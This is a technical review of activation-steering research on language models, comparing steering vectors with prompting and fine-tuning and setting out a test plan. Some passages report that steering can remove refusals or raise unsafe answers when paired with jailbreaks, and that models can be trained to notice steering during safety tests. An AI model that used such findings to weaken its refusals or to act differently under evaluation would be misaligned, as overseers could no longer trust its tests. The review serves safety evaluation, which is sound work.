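In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A task vector replaces the activation with one recorded at the end of a prompt containing examples of a task. DoLa is a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. They did not test Contrastive Activation Addition, so their paper is sometimes hard to compare with other work on steering.

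Each vector was meant to make a model perform one of 11 word tasks, such as translation or naming a country's capital, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows how often a vector reached a given share of the accuracy the same model achieved with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
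| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the default settings, function vectors came within 10% of the five-example accuracy in only a fifth of model-task combinations. Searching over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads raised this to about half. These figures are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues report the best result from the search.

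Settings that suited one model often failed in another. In a Mistral model, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, whereas about 10 had been enough for GPT-J in the original work on function vectors. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. The researchers compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained the differences.

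DoLa clearly improved truthfulness scores on the first Llama model and on Pythia. It made little difference or lowered some scores on the other eight models.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, tested Contrastive Activation Addition by steering refusal in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The effect was smaller in the larger models and peaked about 40% of the way through the layers. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, possibly because safety training had already made the models refuse most harmful requests.

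The evidence for a scaling law is thin. The researchers fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass exactly through three such points, which means that the good fit is not evidence for its shape.

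### Coherence in longer answers

A test that scores only the letter of a multiple-choice answer can't detect text that becomes incoherent after two sentences. Herbster and colleagues, who compared fixed addition with setting a target value, tested open-ended answers and whole conversations. In each conversation, one copy of the model played the user and a steered copy played the assistant. To test honesty, they instructed the assistant in its system prompt to conceal several aspects of a failure, and the user asked about one of them in each of five turns. To test compassion, they used ten-turn conversations with a user in distress.

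Repetition was measured by counting both sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Fixed addition caused much more repetition than the two methods that edit only some tokens.

One of the two is the target-value method. The other reflects a token's component along the steering direction across a threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(t − h·d)d, if h·d < t

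Here d is the unit-length steering direction and t is the threshold. With t = 2 and α = 1, a component of −1 becomes 5, 1.9 becomes 2.1, and 3 stays the same. Tokens that already nearly show the trait therefore hardly change, which may be why reflection preserved general ability best.

The three methods differed little on single answers from Llama 3.3 70B. At their best settings, all three raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. For compassion, fixed addition worked best at layer 29, but at high strengths coherence dropped sharply after layer 30. The coherence score measures only fluency, structure and grammar, not factual accuracy.

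The honesty vector, applied with the two selective methods, also worked in situations unlike its training data. It reduced deception in a game played by several models, doubled the rate at which researchers discovered behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, and restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

### Changes in safety behaviour

A vector built for one trait can change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for personality traits and attitudes, none of which targeted refusal, on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

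On plainly worded harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. It had a much larger effect when combined with simple jailbreak prompts, with some vectors raising the share by as much as 57 points and others lowering it by as much as 50. The effect of steering with a trait's vector was hard to predict from the trait's name.

The cosine similarity between the vector and the model's refusal direction was a better guide. In five of the six models, its correlation with the change in unsafe answers per unit of α was between −0.92 and −0.95. Steering made these models less safe when the vector pointed away from refusal and safer when it pointed towards it. The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, showed no clear relationship.

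Even a small overlap can matter. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 adds about 19 percentage points more unsafe answers per unit of α than a perpendicular one. The line was steeper in larger models. Li and colleagues interpret this as larger models being more sensitive to the overlap, but the cosine doesn't depend on the vector's length, so longer vectors or different activation norms could also make the line steeper.

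To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in safety, the researchers removed the component along that direction from each vector. This consistently reduced the effect on safety. Removing the component is an easy precaution, but it may also weaken the intended behaviour if that behaviour overlaps with refusal.

Safety researchers also use steering in their tests, often assuming that the model can't notice it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report added vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. A steered model's behaviour in a safety test may therefore not match its behaviour elsewhere. Without this training, the models rarely noticed the vectors, and noticing them did not help the models resist their effects.

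### A test plan

The following tests assume that the researcher has already chosen a layer and a value of α.

1. **Use new inputs.** Test on inputs that played no part in building the vector or choosing its settings. Include some that differ from the contrast pairs, for example in topic or system prompt.
2. **Record each input separately.** Report the average change, the share of inputs that move the wrong way, and the worst results. If 30 of 100 inputs move the wrong way, the standard error of that share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. With 500 inputs it would be 2 points. For multiple-choice questions, also compare the results for each answer letter.
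3. **Add random vectors of the same norm.** Apply several of them at the same layer and tokens. If they change the score as much as the steering vector does, the direction isn't responsible for the effect. A vector for an unrelated behaviour is a stricter control, because Shih and colleagues found that other structured directions could work as well as the intended one.
4. **Try both signs of α.** If the vector represents the behaviour, adding it should strengthen the behaviour and subtracting it should weaken it. If both weaken it, the edit may simply be disrupting the model. A concept that is already absent from the unsteered answers can't become any weaker, so this test needs some prompts that bring it up.
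5. **Generate free-form text.** Include conversations of several turns, and score the behaviour, coherence and repetition separately. Generate more than one answer per input without steering to see how much the scores vary by chance. Otherwise, ordinary variation can look like an input moving the wrong way.
6. **Check other abilities.** Include a task where the model has to write out a solution. Multiple-choice tests like the MMLU check on Llama 2 can miss the kind of damage that Bao and colleagues found in school maths.
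7. **Check safety, whatever the vector is for.** Compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests with and without steering, and include some known jailbreaks. Computing the vector's cosine with the refusal direction beforehand shows which way the results are likely to move.

If the inputs on which steering has the opposite effect have something recognisable in common, a gate can exclude them. Otherwise, the researcher needs a different vector or method. Increasing α would raise the average effect but make the failures worse on inputs with a negative slope.

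## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

A fair comparison uses the same model and similar effort for every method. In published comparisons, researchers often put more effort into steering than into prompting. They typically search for the best strength for a vector, then compare the result with a one-sentence prompt that nobody has tried to improve.

The score should also give equal weight to the behaviour, the relevance of the answer and its fluency, because steering can strengthen the behaviour while making the answers worse. Xu and colleagues found that on broad targets, such as sounding enthusiastic, difference-of-means vectors gave Gemma 2 9B an average concept rating of 3.02 out of 4, compared with 2.66 for a plain prompt. But the harmonic means, which also count instruction-following and fluency, were almost equal (3.00 for the vectors and 2.96 for the prompt).

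The next table gives the harmonic means for broad targets on all three models. In the second column, the prompt also includes three example pairs from the data used to train the RePS vectors.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | Difference of means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.85 | 3.33 | 2.68 | 2.87 |

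RePS matches the plain prompt on every model, but a prompt with three examples clearly outperforms it on Qwen and Llama.

Fine-tuning is often missing altogether. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompts.

### What each method needs

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text input | Activations at one or more layers | Weights and gradients |
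| Data | A description, perhaps a few examples | Usually tens to hundreds of contrast pairs or labelled texts | Examples of good answers, or a way to score answers |
| Preparation | Writing and testing the prompt | Building the vector, then searching for a strength | A training run and a search over settings |
| Cost per request | Context space for the prompt | Almost none | None, if the changes are merged into the weights |
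| Changing the behaviour | Edit the text | Swap the vector or change α | Load other weights |

Tuning the steering strength can take much longer than building the vector. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), tuning one coefficient took about an hour per task for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about three hours for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a faster GPU.

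### Personality traits and public figures

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, and prompted it by putting a one-line description of who the model should be before the question. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

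| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering's small leads in the first two rows are only in how strongly the answers show the trait. Averaged over all behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. The steered averages appear to include strengths well past the useful range, so a vector with a tuned strength would score higher. But if its scores were still near these averages, a 2.9-point lead on personality would not make up for the lower relevance and coherence.

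Bas and Novak argue that steering can shift a model's dispositions, such as how outgoing it is, but can't supply knowledge, such as the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium.

The first problem with this explanation is that Llama already has information about Curie, since the same model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted. The vector only had to get the model to use that information. Talking like a pirate also takes little knowledge, yet steering scored more than 20 points lower on archetypes. Xu and colleagues' exact-wording targets are a cleaner test because including the word "hooray" requires no knowledge. Difference-of-means vectors still failed where prompts succeeded.

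A better explanation may be that a fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction. This suits a property that runs through the whole answer, such as warmth. It is less suited to the word "hooray", which should appear only once or twice, or a fact about radium, which should appear only where it is relevant. A prompt's words stay in the context, where later tokens can attend to them when needed. How the vector is built also matters, since RePS vectors sometimes produced exact wording.

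### A cleaner vector against a short prompt

A newer method shows a similar divide between manner and content. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the average activation for a target, such as joy, and subtract the average over all the concepts in the dataset. They then keep only the part of this difference that lies in directions where the target's activations spread more than those of the other concepts. These are the leading eigenvectors of

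A = S_target − r S_other

where S measures how far activations lie from the overall average in each direction, S_other is the average over the other concepts, and r sets how much they count. Suppose the target's spread along two axes is 5 and 4, the others' is 1 and 6, and r = 1. The differences are 4 and −2, so the method keeps only the first axis, and a mean difference of (2, 2) becomes (2, 0).

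This filter removes features that got into the vector by accident. In a test on ten AxBench concepts, about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The unfiltered centred vector's score fell by 46%, and the filtered vector's fell by 12%.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The first three rows run from 0 to 100 and the last from 0 to 2.

| Target | Unsteered | Short prompt | Difference of means | Filtered vector |
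|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Big Five personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Basic emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| AxBench concepts | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Even the ordinary difference of means outperforms the prompt in the first three rows, but the prompt does better on AxBench's narrower concepts. However, the prompt was a short instruction, while Xenos and colleagues tuned the vectors' settings for each concept. On truthfulness, the prompt did worse than no prompt, which suggests a better prompt would have narrowed the gap. In 20-turn conversations, the filtered vector eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted.

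### Summaries

Summarisation tests whether a steered model can still do a task that depends on its input. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each difference-of-means vector from 100 contrast pairs.

Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Steering therefore beat prompting only at the higher strength, and strong steering harmed the summaries. In the 8B Llama, similarity to human-written summaries began to fall once α passed 1.5.

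Before the text broke down into repetition, it began to include made-up facts that suited the target. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article. A fluency check would miss this error. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a vector with α = 0.5 and a matching prompt shifted sentiment by about as much as the vector alone at α = 1.5. But at high strengths, the combination did more damage. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it produced clearly toxic text at moderate strengths where neither method did so alone, so safety tests need to cover the combination as well.

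### Learning from what a prompt does

To train vectors that imitate a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte take an answer that the model wrote when prompted for some trait, and run it through the model again without the prompt. The prompt's effect at token i is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the prompt) − hᵢ(without it)

In a small Llama model prompted to be sycophantic, this difference was largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. The edit they train to reproduce it is

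h′ = h + α max(w·h + b, 0) v

where w, b and v are learned. If w·h + b is 3 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the first token receives 3αv and the second nothing. This addresses the weakness of pushing every token equally. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives some theoretical support for replacing prompts with edits. It shows that, under simplifying assumptions, changing one token's activation can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt.

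For each trait, the training data start as 1,000 answers, ten for each combination of 20 questions and five prompts. A judge model then removes answers that are incoherent or barely show the trait. The vector is therefore trained only on answers where prompting worked, so it could do better than prompting does on average.

The table shows how strongly models expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with each steering method set to give answers as coherent as the prompted ones.

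| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer version matches prompting on the Llama models and beats it by 12 points on Qwen. The single-layer version does worse than prompting on all three models, but far better than the difference of means.

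Format instructions, such as answering in JSON, were harder to imitate. For these, training on the likelihood of good answers worked better than copying the prompt's activations. The next table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, with coherence in brackets. The combined method in the last row steers at a single layer.

| Method | Phi-3 | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
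|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 12 (92) | 11 (94) | 7 (91) | 11 (97) |
| Steering, all layers | 69 (85) | 69 (91) | 61 (84) | 72 (82) |
| Prompt | 73 (85) | 67 (89) | 62 (82) | 86 (95) |
| Prompt and steering | 90 (82) | 83 (85) | 86 (76) | 93 (95) |

Some of these instructions contain a detail that one vector can't encode, such as how many sections to write. With those instructions excluded, all-layer steering beat prompting on three of the four models. When steering and prompting are combined, the prompt supplies the detail and the vector makes the model more likely to comply. This raised compliance by 7 to 24 points but lowered coherence by up to 6 points.

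### Sparse-autoencoder features

In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* replaced the unreliable machine-written labels of sparse-autoencoder features with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. The method measures how often each feature is active in each post and finds the tag, such as "baseball", that this frequency predicts best. It then drops features that have little influence on the output and keeps the 50 best matches on each site.

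To steer, the method sets the feature to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction and z its current value. A feature at 20 with α = 300 therefore adds 280d. As with affine editing, the size of the edit depends on how much of the concept is already there.

On Gemma 2 9B, features for several of the sites came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is inexact because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and the features were tested on simpler ones. Prompting scored higher on the simpler concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA probably would too. LoRA's score is also not hard to beat on this benchmark, since a single RePS vector scored well above it at layer 20 of the same model.

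The same paper calls feature steering "*controlled* damage" and considers it more useful for research than in production. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) measured some of this damage in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the 8B model, steering towards conciseness or diplomacy lowered MMLU accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Steering towards emotional and creative styles lowered it far more. The researchers compared these results with those from simple prompts for the same behaviours and concluded that the damage came mainly from the steering mechanism.

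### Fine-tuning with ten examples

Hsu and colleagues compared steering to LoRA and to ReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations. Each of their 11 tasks, which included translation and step-by-step maths, had only ten example answers, and the test prompts did not state the task. Their own method adds a fixed direction at every layer and sets its strength with a learned linear function of each token's activation. This is similar to the contextual gates used to combine languages and behaviours. The table shows average accuracy on ten of the tasks.

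| Model | Steering, fixed strength | Steering, learned strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

Steering with a fixed strength did worse than LoRA on every model. With a learned strength, it scored highest on three of the four models, though its lead over LoRA on the 8B Llama is too small to be meaningful with 50 test questions per task. Only steering succeeded at the eleventh task, removing refusals.

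However, the methods didn't have equal data. The steering methods used up to 200 additional labelled prompts per task to find the direction, while LoRA and ReFT learned from the ten answers alone. This may be a realistic advantage, since such labels are easy to obtain.

The direction also mattered less than learning the strengths on Qwen, where a random direction with learned strengths averaged 72.4% over all 11 tasks and the proper direction with a fixed strength averaged 65.1%. Much of the improvement on that model must therefore come from training the strength function, which makes the method similar to fine-tuning. The proper directions could also be used to detect the concept in a prompt. In the 8B Llama, their accuracy averaged 95%, compared with 72% for the directions LoRA had learned and 67% for random ones.

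Fixed steering strengths were good enough for sentiment and writing style, but on step-by-step maths they reached only 42% accuracy, compared with 76% for learned strengths. This fits the idea that a fixed strength works well for properties that apply to the whole answer.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights and used this method to train only one steering vector per layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that means learning 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers instead of 8 billion. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

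| Model | Untrained, sampled | Untrained, most likely token | Vectors at all layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recover 97% of the gain from full fine-tuning in Qwen and 96% in Llama, measured from the sampled baseline where training starts. But always choosing the most likely token achieves 36% of that gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama without any training. Much of the gain from either kind of training, particularly in Llama, may therefore come from making the output less random. Using vectors also reduces the number of trained parameters more than the computing time, since each training step still needed 2,048 generated answers.

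A single vector at the best layer of Qwen reached about 40%, and one at the last layer reached 29%. The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no layer follows it, so it can only raise the logits of the tokens it points towards. In Qwen, it raises the logit of "To" the most. The same vector is added at every position, but it mainly changes the first word of the answer, where "To" is already a plausible choice.

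Sinii and colleagues checked this by adding "To" to the end of each of the untrained model's prompts. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the corresponding word is "Step" and the effect is weaker. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, so adding a single word to the prompt can replace this vector.

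The vector one layer earlier raised accuracy more. It acts mostly through the final MLP and makes words that continue the working more likely, such as "calculations" rather than "solution".

Vectors sometimes carry over to related models. Vectors trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter base Qwen model improved its instruction-tuned version by 94% as much as vectors trained on that version itself. But vectors from the 7-billion-parameter maths model made the instruction-tuned model of the same size perform worse.

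### Persona vectors during use and during training

Steering can also change what fine-tuning does to a model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits like sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations under prompts that ask for the trait and under prompts that ask for its opposite. Subtracting the vector while the model is in use can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector while the model trains on data that would teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The operator removes the vector after training.

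Chen and Andy Arditi recommend steering during training because it preserves MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also leaves refusals unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained when they trained with the vector at α = 3. It also shows how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded after training without and with the vector.

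| Model | Sycophancy left | Attack success | Hallucination left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% → 12% | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 20% → 14% | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 48% → 48% | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Using the vector to prevent hallucination changed the success rate of attacks far more than it changed the rate of hallucination. The models mostly became safer, possibly in part because training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and the vector limited this damage. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in a second test rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs and coherence stayed level, so the usual capability checks would not have revealed these changes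 in safety.

Subtracting the vector during use pushed both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40%. These lower rates don't show that steering works better during use than during training, because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time. They did not measure MMLU for steering during use. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that how much steering during use harms a model depends on where the edit is made, and that subtracting a trait at selected attention heads preserved MMLU better than doing so in the residual stream.

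### Choosing a method

Some model developers' experiments with steering did not lead to a product. Google's project on Gemini 1.5 ended when its steering vectors no longer beat improved prompts. Anthropic's 2024 case study tested whether steering with sparse-autoencoder features could reduce social bias. Steering during safety evaluations is a separate use. Its aim is to learn about a model, so damage that would be unacceptable in a product may be tolerable.

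For an operator with full access to a model, the results suggest the following starting points.

| Task | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-off instructions, exact wording, or imitating a particular person | Prompt | A fixed vector can't choose when each detail should appear |
| A broad trait or tone | Prompt with a few examples | It matches or beats vectors, with less tuning |
| A tone that users can turn up or down | Difference-of-means vector | α gives a continuous control, within the coherent range |
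| More reliable formatting | Prompt and a trained vector | The combination beat either method alone |
| A long, fixed instruction that takes up context | Vectors at all layers, trained to imitate the prompt | They matched or beat prompts for personas |
| A rule that users try to override | Trained vector, tested against a system prompt | User instructions weakened it less |
| A task with about ten example answers | Steering with a learned strength, or LoRA | The better one depends on the model |
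| Maths problems with checkable answers | Vectors at every layer, trained by reinforcement learning | They came within a point of full fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning data that may teach a bad trait | Persona vector during training | It limits the trait, but refusals need retesting |
| Finding out what a feature does | Sparse-autoencoder feature | Steering tests the label directly |
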